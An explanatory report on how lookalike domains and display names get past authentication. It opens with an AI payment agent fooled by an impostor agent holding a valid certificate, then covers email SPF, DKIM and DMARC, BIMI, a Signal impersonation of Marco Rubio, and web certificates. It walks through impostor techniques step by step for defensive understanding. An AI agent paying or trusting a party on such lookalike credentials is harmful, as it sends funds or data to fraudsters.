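# Lookalike Names and AI Agent Identity: What Authentication Leaves Open

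## What authentication proves, and what a name shows

Authentication means checking that a party controls a cryptographic key, internet domain or account. A browser authenticates a website before opening an encrypted connection, and a mail server can authenticate the domain a message came from. Since 2024 developers have proposed similar checks for AI agents, programs built on language models that take actions such as browsing, buying or calling other software.

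These checks leave a gap because people know companies by their names and logos, and almost anyone can register a name very close to a familiar one and get a valid credential for it. A lookalike name is a validly registered name chosen to pass for another party's. Fraudsters used such names in email, on the web and in app stores long before anyone built AI agents.

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe how this could go wrong with a payment in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a proposal for giving agents verifiable names. They submitted it as individuals in April 2026, so it has no standing as an internet standard. In their example, a company uses an agent to pay its bills and owes a supplier $50,000. A program that claims to be the supplier's invoicing agent presents a web address and a certificate as its credentials. But an attacker has registered a similar domain, something like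 `payments-supplier.example.com`, and holds a valid certificate for it. Courtney and colleagues write that the payment agent "has no way to tell this impostor from the real supplier".

Nobody in the story breaks any cryptography. The impostor owns the domain, applied for the certificate in the ordinary way and got it.

### Key, identifier and display name

A public-key signature depends on two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone else can then check the signature using the message and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key made the signature and nobody has altered the message since. A successful check therefore ties the message to a key but doesn't identify who holds that key.

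A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and other software already trust, signs a statement that a certain public key goes with a certain identifier. The identifier is the exact string that a machine checks, usually a domain name. For the most common type, the domain validation (DV) certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to publish a given value in the domain's records or on its web server. Stricter certificates also cover the applicant's organisation, but Courtney and colleagues note that operators rarely use them for addresses that only programs connect to.

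The display name is the free-text label or logo that a person reads, in a layer above the key and the identifier. The ANS draft requires everyone who registers an agent to supply one, up to 64 characters long, for people browsing agent directories. It is not part of the identifier. An agent at `support.example.com` may have the display name "Acme Support Agent", but proving control of the domain does not establish any link with a company called Acme.

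In the $50,000 story, the signature check shows that the agent holds the key, and the certificate links that key to a domain. Neither shows that the domain belongs to the supplier the company has in mind. A payment agent with the supplier's domain on file from the original contract could compare the two domains and refuse to pay, but an agent that took the address from the invoice would have nothing to compare it with. The information needed to close this gap has to come from outside the certificate. Courtney and colleagues allow an optional field for a legal entity identifier, a global code for registered organisations. But in their list of threats, they respond to impersonation with certificates and proof that the agent holds its private key, and the impostor in their own opening story could supply both.

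### Ways to resemble a name

Take an invented pump maker, Marlow Pumps, which owns `marlowpumps.example`. (Standards bodies keep the ending .example for documentation, so nobody can register any of these.)

| Kind | What the impostor does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling, or typosquatting | Registers the name with a slip in it | `marlowpmups.example` |
| Homograph | Uses different characters that look the same on screen | `rnarlowpumps.example`, with r and n in place of m |
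| Affix | Adds a plausible word before or after | `marlowpumps-billing.example` |
| Misleading subdomain | Puts the known name in front of an unrelated domain | `marlowpumps.invoice-desk.example` |
| Copied display name or logo | Types the known name into a free-text field | "Marlow Pumps Accounts", at `qx71.example` |
| Takeover of an abandoned name | Registers a name that the real owner let lapse | `marlowpumps-spares.example`, once the firm's parts shop |

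The list is not complete. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) includes the same name under a different ending. It also describes a worse version of the copied display name, in which a sender types a whole trusted email address into the name field, and some mail programs show only that address and hide the real one. The survey *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020) adds soundsquatting, which uses names that sound alike.

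Careful reading helps against some of these much more than others. Someone who knows the right spelling can catch a misspelling. A reader can't spot a good homograph, though a program comparing the strings character by character will. An affix leaves no error to find, because real companies often register names like `marlowpumps-billing`. The abandoned name is the hardest case because only its owner has changed, so it will match even a stored copy of the correct string.

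Subdomains mislead because domain names run from right to left. The registered domain is the ending plus the label just before it, and its owner can put any words further to the left. Mohan (2026), in *When AI Makes Everything Look Real, the Domain Still Tells the Truth*, argues that the registered domain remains one of the clearest signs of who is behind a site. Mohan works for Identity Digital, a domain company, and so has a commercial interest, but the advice on reading addresses is sound. One example is a fraudulent address that put "ftc", for the US Federal Trade Commission, in front of the registered domain `reportfraud.tech`. The genuine site is `reportfraud.ftc.gov`. A reader who follows Mohan's advice will correctly examine `reportfraud.tech`, but can't tell that it is fake without already knowing that the commission uses `ftc.gov`.

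### Counting the neighbours of one name

Many similar names exist even under a strict definition of "similar". For example, a strict definition might allow only one edit to "paypal" under a single ending such as .com. The edit could change, add or drop one character, or swap two neighbouring ones. Domain names may use 37 characters (26 letters, 10 digits and the hyphen), and a hyphen may not come first or last.

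- Substitutions: each of the 6 positions can take 36 other characters, and 6 × 36 = 216. Two of these put a hyphen at an end, which leaves 214.
- Insertions: there are 7 gaps and 37 characters, and 7 × 37 = 259. Some results coincide, since adding a "p" before or after the first "p" gives "ppaypal" either way. That happens once for each of the 6 letters, so 253 distinct strings remain. Two have a hyphen at an end, which leaves 251.
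- Deletions: 6.
- Adjacent swaps: 5, because no letter stands next to its twin.

The total is 214 + 251 + 6 + 5 = 476. By the same reasoning, a name of *n* letters with no doubled letter has 74*n* + 32 neighbours, so a ten-letter one has 772.

A company could buy all 476, but it would then have to do the same under every other ending. Those purchases would still not address affixes, whose number has no practical limit.

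Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal between January and May 2026 and that at least five scanning engines flagged as malicious. They judged that attackers had created about 1.36 million of these rather than hijacking someone else's site. Of the attacker-created domains, 114,034 (8.4%) contained the name of a well-known brand, including 19,511 that contained "whatsapp".

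The 8.4% is rough and could be too high or too low. Mashood and Nabeel searched for the exact brand string, so they would have missed `paypa1`. In the other direction, they matched Logitech on the letters "logi", which also occur in "login", and it ranked as their second most impersonated brand, with 5,900 domains. They also assumed that any domain at least three years old at first detection was a legitimate site that attackers had hijacked, which may have misclassified some long-lived impostors. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and Lever, 2017), a study of the affix kind across almost six years of domain records, found that almost 60% of abusive names lasted more than 1,000 days. Still, most attack domains in the 2026 data probably resemble no brand. Many are short strings that look machine-made, and their owners presumably rely on the page, the message or the display name to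 deceive people.

### Zooko's triangle and petnames

Zooko's triangle is the standard starting point for asking whether a better naming system could rule out lookalikes. It comes from Zooko Wilcox's *Names* (2001), which considers three properties of names: people can read and remember them, no central authority controls them, and they are secure. "Secure" here means only that an attacker cannot make a lookup return the wrong value, given some universal policy on who owns which name.

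A name can be a cryptographic hash of the thing it refers to (a short fingerprint computed from the content). Such a name is secure without an authority, because anyone can recompute the hash and see whether it matches, but nobody can remember it. A memorable name can't be checked this way, so somebody has to decide who owns it. The domain name system relies on a central authority to make names both memorable and secure. A system that lets anyone point any name anywhere is not secure. Wilcox doubted that any design could make names memorable and secure without a central authority, but admitted to having no proof and invited readers to show otherwise.

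Blockchains looked like a counterexample, because Namecoin arguably has all three properties as Wilcox defines them. Namecoin began in 2011 as an offshoot of Bitcoin and keeps its names in a public ledger that thousands of computers can extend and none controls. To register a name, a user first publishes a hash of it, so that nobody watching can grab it, then waits for 12 more blocks to be added to the ledger before revealing the name. The first claim stands, and after that only the holder of the right private key can change the entry.

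Namecoin went badly in practice. In *An empirical study of Namecoin and lessons for decentralized namespace design*, Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues examined roughly 120,000 registered names and found 28 that were not held by squatters and had nontrivial content. Joseph Bonneau, a co-author, wondered in an email whether a secure system solves Zooko's triangle at all if squatters hold most of the desirable names, given how vaguely people had defined "human-meaningful". Natanael (2015) replied in *Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle* that a ledger has no trustworthy source of facts about the outside world, and that using one to establish more than "the holder of the public key X says Y" gets messy. This limit applies well beyond Namecoin.

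Later systems drew far more users and have the full lookalike problem. Blockchain naming services let people send cryptocurrency to a readable name instead of a long address. In *Typosquatting 3.0*, Muzammil, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.9 million names from three of these services and found tens of thousands of typosquatting names, aimed at up to 37% of the most popular legitimate names. Seventy-four targeted the inventor of Ethereum. They also found thousands of cases in which one sender had paid both a legitimate name and a near copy of it, with an average transaction of $1,790 to the copy. It is reasonable to infer that these payments were mistakes, but the ledger does not record which name a sender typed. Every lookup in those cases worked correctly, returning the address registered to the name the sender entered, even if it was the wrong name.

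The word "secure" is ambiguous here. By Wilcox's definition the domain name system is secure, because a lookup of `paypa1.com` returns exactly what the owner of `paypa1.com` put there. Marc Stiegler, in a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Petnames* (2006), classed domain names as global and memorable but *not* secure, and gave phishing as the evidence. The two versions of the triangle classify domain names differently because only Stiegler's treats lookalike names as a security failure. A naming system that has all three of Wilcox's properties can therefore still fail to meet Stiegler's.

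Stiegler's answer was the petname, a private name that a user assigns to a key or address already known to be right. According to Financial Cryptography's *Marc Stiegler* (2005), the idea came out of a project called Electric Communities and spread by word of mouth until Stiegler wrote it up. *Petnames* (Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the contact list on a phone. The phone shows "Mom" because its owner attached that word to a number, so a stranger who calls herself Mom does not get the label. Two other types of name supplement the petname. An edge name comes from someone the user already knows, as in "Alyssa ⇒ Ben Bitdiddle". A proposed name is whatever a party calls itself, and the paper's design keeps it from colliding with a known name. When an unfamiliar branch of a pizza chain calls, for example, the phone shows "Pizza Piano.2".

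A user who had saved `paypal.com` under a petname would see that petname in the browser at that site but not at `paypa1.com`. The supplier's domain in the payment agent's files would work the same way. But the method depends on a correct first introduction, so it gives little help with a party the user has never dealt with, unless somebody trustworthy supplies an edge name. It also requires people to notice that a familiar label is missing, and Stiegler's evidence on that point came from informal experiments. A petname attached to a domain stays in place even if the domain lapses and a stranger buys it. Attaching the petname to a public key avoids this problem, because the stranger would also need the private key.

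Wilcox had already proposed a similar arrangement, in which a program on the user's computer translates hash-based names into readable ones. Wilcox noted a drawback: people cannot speak such names to each other or print them on a billboard.

### Displacement, and how to test for it

When engineers make an exact name hard to forge, impostors may switch to similar names, which is called displacement. A rise in lookalike names does not by itself prove displacement, though people often treat it as proof because the explanation sounds so plausible.

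A proper test needs to count both frauds that forge the real name and frauds that use a similar one, in the same setting over the same years. If displacement is happening, forgeries should fall once the block takes effect, and frauds using similar names should rise at about the same time. Ideally, these changes would be larger where the block applies than where it doesn't. Some made-up numbers show why both counts matter.

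| Invented case | Forged names, before and after | Similar names, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 1,000, then 300 | 200, then 900 |
| All fraud grows | 1,000, then 2,000 | 200, then 400 |
| Forgery falls and nobody moves | 1,000, then 300 | 200, then 200 |

Anyone who counted only frauds that used similar names would see a rise in the first two cases and might call both displacement. Percentages can mislead too. In the last case, the share of frauds using similar names rises from 17% to 40%, although no impostor has changed method and total fraud has fallen by more than half.

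When a credential becomes free, it creates another false signal, an apparent rise in impersonation. Suppose 1,000 impostor sites use similar names both before and after certificates become free, and the number with a valid certificate goes from 50 to 800. A chart of "impostors with valid certificates" would show a sixteenfold rise, even though the number of impostors had not changed.

Even if some fraud does shift from forged names to similar ones, the shift can be partial. If forgery fell by 700 and similar names rose by only 100, the block would have done a lot of good. The counts also don't measure how much harm each fraud does, and an exact copy of a name probably fools more people than a near copy.

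The measurements above do not settle whether impostors turned to lookalike names because forgery became harder. Kintis and colleagues saw affix names become more active year over year, but they have no matching series for forgery. Mashood and Nabeel's data cover only five months. The blockchain services are the most useful case because forgery was never easy there, as only the key holder can change where a name points. Muzammil and colleagues found that typosquatting registrations on these services still rose year over year, so lookalikes can multiply even when impostors are not moving away from forgery.

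## Email: sender authentication and the similar domain

An email gives its sender's address in two places. The server that delivers a message opens with a MAIL command containing a return address, and the message itself has a From line, which mail programs show to the reader. Postel (1982), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, set out the MAIL command as part of SMTP, the rules by which machines pass mail to each other. Under those rules, the sending machine could fill in any address, and nothing compared either address with the machine's real owner. More than thirty years later, Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)*, wrote that any machine could still use any domain name in either place.

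### SPF and DKIM

Engineers have since added three checks. All of them depend on the domain name system (DNS), where a domain's owner publishes records that any computer can look up.

SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the machines allowed to send its mail. Marlow Pumps, the invented firm from the table of lookalikes, might publish the record `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`. It lists one machine by its internet address, and `-all` means that no other machine is authorized. The receiving server takes the domain from the MAIL command, fetches that domain's record and checks whether it lists the connecting machine's address. Kitterman advises against applying the record to other email addresses in the message without the domain owner's approval, because the results are sometimes wrong. Mailing lists, for example, nearly always rewrite the address in the MAIL command, but some leave the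 others unchanged.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) specifies a way to tie a domain to a key. The domain's owner publishes a public key in the DNS, and the owner's mail server signs outgoing messages with the matching private key. The signature goes in an added header, whose `d=` field names the signing domain. A valid signature means that the owner of that domain has claimed some responsibility for the message. The signer may not be the author, since many companies pay another firm to send their mail.

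Neither check verifies the address in the From line. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, gives the example of an attacker who writes somebody else's address there and signs the message with a key for the attacker's own domain. DKIM passes because the signature belongs to the domain in the `d=` field.

### DMARC and alignment

The third check, DMARC, closes that gap. Kucherawy and Zwicky (2015) described it in *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, an informational document. In May 2026, Herr and Levine (2026) replaced that document with a new version under the same title, which is on the internet's official standards track.

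DMARC adds a comparison, called alignment, between the domain in the From line and the domains that SPF and DKIM have authenticated. Let F be the domain in the From line, S the domain that passed SPF and D the domain that passed DKIM. Let org(x) be the organisational domain of x, which is usually the registered domain. If a DMARC record covers F, the message passes when

org(S) = org(F) or org(D) = org(F).

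A message passes if either S or D aligns with F. A message that failed both earlier checks has no S or D to compare, so it fails. Under this "relaxed" alignment, `foo.example.com` aligns with `news.example.com` but `foo.example.net` does not. An owner can instead ask for "strict" alignment, where S or D must equal F exactly, but Herr and Levine write that nearly all owners have found the relaxed form sufficient.

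The domain owner also uses the DMARC record to request how receivers handle mail that fails. The owner can set `p=none` to express no preference, `p=quarantine` to have failures treated as suspicious, or `p=reject` to have them refused. Receivers may also send the owner reports on mail that uses the domain. They don't have to follow the owner's request, and they have some reason for caution because legitimate mail can fail. A forwarded message arrives from a machine that the author's SPF record doesn't list, and if the forwarder changed the text, the DKIM signature breaks too.

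### One forged message and one from a similar domain

Suppose an impostor who owns `qx71.example` writes to a customer of Marlow Pumps and asks for payment to a new bank account. Marlow Pumps uses SPF and DKIM and publishes a DMARC policy of `p=reject`, which the customer's mail server enforces.

The impostor first forges `accounts@marlowpumps.example` in the From line. If the impostor used the same domain in the MAIL command, the message would fail SPF, because the impostor's machine is not on the Marlow Pumps list. So the impostor puts `qx71.example` there, lists the machine in that domain's own SPF record, and signs the message with that domain's key. SPF and DKIM both pass. The server then compares `qx71.example` with `marlowpumps.example`, finds that they don't align, and refuses the message because the policy is `p=reject`.

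On the next attempt, the impostor registers `marlowpumps-billing.example`, publishes SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it, and sends the same request from there. All the domains now agree, so the message passes every check. The customer sees an invoice from an address that contains the supplier's name.

The impostor could even have skipped the new registration, kept `qx71.example` and used "Marlow Pumps" as the display name. DMARC also does not check the part of an address before the @ sign, and Veit and colleagues point out that whoever controls the domain can set it to anything.

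| | Forged address | Similar domain | Copied display name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address in the From line | `accounts@marlowpumps.example` | `accounts@marlowpumps-billing.example` | `marlowpumps@qx71.example` |
| Domain that SPF and DKIM authenticate | `qx71.example` | `marlowpumps-billing.example` | `qx71.example` |
| SPF and DKIM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Alignment | No | Yes | Yes |
| DMARC | Fail | Pass | Pass |

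An authentication pass gives the receiver a reliable domain to attach a reputation to. Herr and Levine write that it carries no judgement about the message or the domain's owner, and does not mean the message is safe to deliver. Reputation does hamper the impostor a little, since a domain registered last week has no good record with spam filters and can't use the one that Marlow Pumps has built up.

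### Why the designers left similar names out

These limits are deliberate. Kucherawy and Zwicky wrote in 2015 that DMARC directly combats only certain forms of exact-domain forgery. They added that it "does not address the use of visually similar domain names", which they called cousin domains, or the abuse of display names. Herr and Levine kept both exclusions in 2026 and dropped only the term "cousin domains".

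The 2015 text gives its reasons most fully for display names. Kucherawy and Zwicky thought that defences needed more study, and they went through three:

- If the display name contains an email address, run DMARC on the domain in that address. Impostors could get round this by not putting an address there, and some honest software, such as a bug tracker that relays users' messages, does put one there.
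- Show the display name only when DMARC passes. An impostor can easily arrange a pass, as the third column of the table shows.
- Show the display name only when DMARC passes and the address is already among the reader's known contacts.

They did not object to the last idea, which resembles Stiegler's petnames and has the same limits. Herr and Levine say only that display-name attacks are out of scope and omit the list of defences.

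Neither text gives a separate reason for excluding similar domains, but two general design choices explain much of it. DMARC builds on SPF and DKIM, which authenticate only domains. The designers also wanted it to work across the whole internet without third parties or prior agreements between senders and receivers. To reject `marlowpumps-billing.example` as an impostor, a receiver would have to know whether Marlow Pumps owns it, and no record at the impostor's domain can establish that.

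### Adoption before and after the bulk-sender rules

DMARC spread slowly until large mailbox providers began to require it. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Yahoo introduced similar rules that year. Microsoft followed in May 2025, according to DMARCguard's *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026), and in November 2025 Gmail began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules.

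Several groups have counted domains that publish a DMARC record. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) collects scans from before the rules, and EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* covers the years before and after them. Berezin, writing on the site RIPE Labs, and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, also counted how many publishers ask receivers to act on failures. EasyDMARC and DMARCguard both sell email authentication services.

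| Count | Domains examined | Publish a DMARC record | Publishers that ask for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lazy Gatekeepers* | Top million, 2014 | 0.5% | |
| *Lazy Gatekeepers* | Top million, 2018 | 5.1% | |
| EasyDMARC | Top 1.8 million, 2023 | 29.1% | |
| EasyDMARC | Top 1.8 million, 2025 | 47.7% | |
| EasyDMARC | Top 1.8 million, early 2026 | 52.1% | |
| Berezin | Top million, 2026 | 45.8% | 46.9% |
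| Internet Society | Domains it observed | 58.1% | 64.0% |

Because the samples differ, only the EasyDMARC rows can be compared over time. They show a rise of almost 19 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, a period that includes the Google and Yahoo rules. Berezin also sees a step in the data that the 2024 rules "clearly drove". Popular domains are more likely to have records than the rest. DMARCguard scanned 5.49 million domains and found records at only 30.4% of them.

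The last column matters more for forgery. Multiplying the two percentages shows that the owners of about 21% of all domains in Berezin's scan, and 37% in the Internet Society's, ask receivers to act on forged messages. Berezin used the tighter definition, counting only owners who apply the request to all failing mail, and found that the enforcing share of publishers had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. The providers' rules don't require enforcement. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft each accept a record with `p=none`, as DMARCguard shows with quotations from all three.

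Google has reported large drops in unauthenticated mail, but unauthenticated mail is not the same as forged mail. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Google said that an earlier requirement for some form of authentication had cut the unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%. After the 2024 rules, it reported a further 65% reduction and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The count falls when a dentist's office sets up SPF, just as it does when a fraudster gives up, and it never includes messages from an impostor who sets up authentication correctly on a similar domain.

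### Forged addresses against other methods

The best available breakdown of phishing emails by impersonation method comes from *PiMRef* (2025), which presents a detector that compares the identity an email claims with the domain that sent it. In PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, 10% forged the sender's address. The other 90% claimed somebody's identity while using an account or domain the attacker controlled. That 90% includes similar domains, copied display names and messages that only sign off as a known company, so it is not a count of lookalike domains.

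A collection of emails that people received leaves out the ones that servers refused, so the 90% doesn't establish that DMARC drove nine-tenths of phishers to other methods. Suppose attackers send 900 forged messages and 900 others, and servers refuse 800 of the forged ones. The collection then holds 100 forged messages and 900 others, a 10/90 split, though no attacker has changed method. *PiMRef* also suggests that attackers have a motive that doesn't depend on DMARC, since imitating an identity in the content is easier and takes only the writing of an email.

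An older sample gives some idea of how things stood before the bulk-sender rules. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) compared clean and phishing mail to organisations in January 2020:

| Kind of mail | Passed DMARC | Passed at least one of SPF and DKIM | Passed both SPF and DKIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.0% | 39.6% | 10.0% |
| Phishing | 10.4% | 23.3% | 10.1% |

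A DMARC pass was about three times as common in clean mail as in phishing, so it was useful evidence that a message was clean, but far from proof. Passing both SPF and DKIM did not help the receiver tell the two apart. One phishing message in ten already passed DMARC four years before the Google and Yahoo rules. Some of these probably came from hijacked accounts or free webmail, which can pass without a lookalike domain. The other 89.6% were not necessarily all forgeries, because a message from a domain with no DMARC record can't pass either.

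The two samples can't be compared to show that the share of phishing that passes the checks rose from 10% in 2020 to 90% in 2025. One sample is mail to organisations and the other is a public collection, and one figure is based on DMARC results while the other is based on whether the attacker forged an address.

None of these measurements isolates cause, because none tracks forgeries and imitations of the same organisations before and after enforcement. A 2017 US government order suited such a test, as it required civilian federal agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC with a reject policy within a year. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), DMARC adoption among those agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. The change was sharp, its date is known, and the bodies the order did not cover are an obvious comparison group. But the published figure measures adoption, not fraud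 against the agencies. Displacement in email is plausible, since similar domains are the natural next step for a forger blocked by the checks, but its size is unknown.

### Authenticating the logo

An industry group developed Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) in 2018 to extend the checks from the domain to something readers recognise, and Gmail adopted it in July 2021. If a sender's mail passes DMARC, a mail program that supports BIMI can show the sender's logo beside the message. In May 2023 Gmail added a blue check mark for senders who also hold a Verified Mark Certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for a registered trademark logo and its domain. *Gmail now offers a new checkmark for emails* (Bailey and Hall, 2023) describes the certificates on behalf of Entrust, which sells them and issued the first one in September 2019.

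In principle, the certificate protects against the similar domain. The owner of `marlowpumps-billing.example` can type any display name, but a certificate authority should refuse to certify the Marlow Pumps trademark for that domain. The protection works only if the real firm has paid for a certificate and the customer notices when the logo is missing. A small pump maker may well have no trademark, in which case neither its real invoices nor the fake ones would show a certified logo.

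Less than a month after the check marks appeared, Chris Plummer, a cybersecurity professional in New Hampshire, received an email impersonating the delivery company UPS, with its logo and the blue check mark. CyberScoop's *Security professional's tweet forces big change to Google email authentication* reports that Plummer traced the message from a Facebook account through a block of British internet addresses and Microsoft's Office 365 to Gmail. On 31 May Google closed Plummer's bug report as "won't fix – intended behavior". Plummer appealed and posted about it on Twitter, and the next day Google reopened the case at high priority.

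The sender's address was at a domain that included "ups.com", as 9to5Google reported, so the message did not rely on a similar domain. The weakness was in the check behind the logo. Gmail accepted either SPF or DKIM as the basis for the mark, and DMARC requires only one aligned result. Palisade, an email security vendor, explains that UPS had authorised a shared mail platform to send for it. An SPF record lists machines, not their customers, so if a domain lists a platform used by thousands of firms, a stranger's message sent through the same machines can also pass. Jonathan Rudenberg, a security researcher, reproduced this by sending forged mail to Gmail through Microsoft 365.

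Google blamed a third party's vulnerability and began to require DKIM for the check mark, a change it expected to finish within the week. The fix makes sense because a stranger on a shared platform doesn't automatically have UPS's signing key. Microsoft told Rudenberg that the receiving provider is responsible for checking a message's origin. The mark, which Plummer expected users to trust, relied on a weak check, so the failure of that check did more harm than an ordinary forgery.

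### A State Department address on Signal

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name `marco.rubio@state.gov` and began contacting officials as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the department's warning to its posts abroad. The impostor approached at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two got voicemails, and one got a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. The department thought the impostor was using AI-generated text and voice messages to gain access to information or accounts.

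The name looked like an email address but wasn't a working one, according to an NBC News report quoted by ASIS International, a security industry association. The account holder had typed it into a free-text field on Signal, so email's defences had no bearing on it. The 2017 order covered the State Department's domain, and anyone who forged that address in an email would have had to get past DMARC wherever the receiver enforced it. The attack resembles the one that Kucherawy and Zwicky described in 2015, in which a display name contains an email address. They proposed running DMARC on that address, a fix that could not apply on Signal.

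It is hard to say how much the AI-made voice added. Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, quotes an official who called the hoaxes "not very sophisticated" and said they had failed. The FBI had already warned that spring about text and voice messages from people posing as senior officials. In a separate case, somebody posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, phoned and texted prominent people. Some people who were called heard a voice like hers, but the calls did not come from her number. A recipient could have caught the impersonation by comparing the number with a saved contact, whatever the voice sounded like.

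The impostor in the Rubio case had a simple reason to pick Signal. That March, a journalist whom officials had added to a group chat by mistake revealed that Rubio and other senior members of the government were using the app to discuss military strikes. So although the case looks like displacement from a protected email domain to an unprotected app, it may not be.

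## Web certificates: valid encryption on impostor sites

The web has the same gap as email, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly. The owner of `marlowpumps-billing.example` can get a certificate for that domain within minutes, and visitors' browsers will then encrypt everything they send to the impostor. For years browsers displayed signs meant to show people whose site they had reached, but browser makers have since removed most of them, partly because of what researchers found.

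### What a browser checks

When somebody opens an address that begins with `https`, the server sends its certificate, and the browser checks that:

- the certificate covers the exact host name in the address
- its signatures lead back to a certificate authority on the browser's list of trusted ones
- it is in date, and the browser knows of no revocation
- the server holds the matching private key, which it proves by signing part of the opening exchange.

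The impostor's site passes all of these checks. Stripe's *TLS Certificates*, a guide for the payment company's customers, describes a setting where the same checks work well. A shop's software connects to Stripe using a host name already in its code, so a valid certificate for that name shows that it has reached Stripe. Someone who clicks a link in an email usually has no stored name to compare with the site's.

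For a domain validation (DV) certificate, the certificate authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. For organisation validation (OV) and extended validation (EV) certificates, it also checks the identity of the organisation applying.

| Kind | What the authority checks | What browsers used to show |
|---|---|---|
| Domain validation (DV) | Control of the domain | Padlock |
| Organisation validation (OV) | Control of the domain, and that the organisation exists | The same padlock |
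| Extended validation (EV) | Control of the domain, and the organisation's legal registration, under stricter common rules | Padlock and company name, often in green |

All three encrypt equally well. OV did little for ordinary visitors, because they had to open the certificate to find the organisation's name.

### The padlock and the green bar

Stebila (2010) lists what people were usually told to look for: `https` at the start of the address, the correct domain, a padlock, and the signs of an EV certificate. The `https` and the padlock show only that the connection is encrypted. People learned to take the padlock to mean that a site was safe, which did little harm while few fraudsters bothered with certificates.

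Extended validation (EV) certificates were the certificate industry's attempt to tell people who ran a website. From 2007, Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for sites with an EV certificate and displayed the company's legal name. The industry's guidelines listed showing a site's legal identity as a main purpose and fighting phishing as a secondary one. Under the early rules, only incorporated bodies qualified, so sole traders could not get the green bar.

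Legal names also caused confusion on legitimate sites. A careful visitor to the personal finance site `mint.com` might have been suspicious because its EV certificate named the site's owner, "Intuit Inc."

### Free certificates and the rise in encrypted phishing

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues free DV certificates, and its software requests and renews them automatically. This removed a cost for impostors as well as for legitimate site owners.

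In March 2017 Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a company that sells certificates, counted 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the name, all issued since the start of 2016. From a sample of 1,000, Lynch estimated that 96.7% belonged to phishing sites. There were probably fewer sites than certificates, because a Let's Encrypt certificate lasted only 90 days and a site that stayed up longer would need another.

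The security company PhishLabs found that about a quarter of all phishing sites used HTTPS in autumn 2017, 74% at the end of 2019, 84% at the end of 2020 and 82% in the second quarter of 2021. By then the padlock was nearly useless for telling a fake site from a real one.

Much of that rise would have happened anyway. Honest sites were moving to HTTPS too. According to Let's Encrypt, encrypted pages rose from 45% of Firefox page loads at the end of 2016 to 65% in November 2017 and 81% in February 2020. Some hosting companies began to install certificates automatically, so an impostor could get one without asking for it. Browsers also started to penalise plain HTTP. In January 2017 Chrome began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Since a fake login page has to ask for a password,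 its owner had a good reason to get a certificate.

The PhishLabs series measures how many impostors obtained a free certificate. It does not show that they moved from forged names to similar ones. Phishing pages were already using lookalike addresses such as `paypal-signin03.com` a decade before Let's Encrypt.

### What people notice

Several experiments tested whether people could use the browser's signs to spot a fake. In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 people 19 sites and asked which were genuine. Seven were real, nine were copies of actual phishing attacks, and the researchers built the other three themselves. The participants judged about 40% of the sites wrongly, even though they knew some were fake and so were probably more alert than they would have been at home.

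The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West site at `bankofthevvest.com`, with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including a customer of the bank with expert security knowledge. Six people clicked a certificate authority's logo on the page, which opened the authority's real page confirming the real bank's certificate. Some trusted the site because of an animated bear that they thought would be hard to copy. On average, the people it fooled were more confident in their answer than the two who got it right.

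Most participants (77%) also made the opposite mistake, taking a real page of the broker E*Trade for a fake because a contractor hosted it at `etrade.everypath.com`. Real companies use addresses that look like affix squatting, so a suspicious reader will reject some legitimate sites.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, wanted to know what people would do when a sign went missing and they hadn't been told to look for it. They recruited 67 customers of one bank to carry out routine tasks on its website. Some used test accounts and played a role, while others used their own accounts. The researchers removed the signs of safety one by one:

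| What participants saw | Entered their password anyway | Of those using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| No `https` and no padlock | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Also no personal image, which the bank had told them to check for | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page security warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The order was the same for everyone, so some people may have grown suspicious by the time they reached the warning. The difference is still large, since almost nobody reacted when something was missing, even an image they had chosen themselves, while nearly half stopped at a warning page that interrupted them. People who risked their own accounts were more careful than the role players, so role-play studies probably overstate how careless people are.

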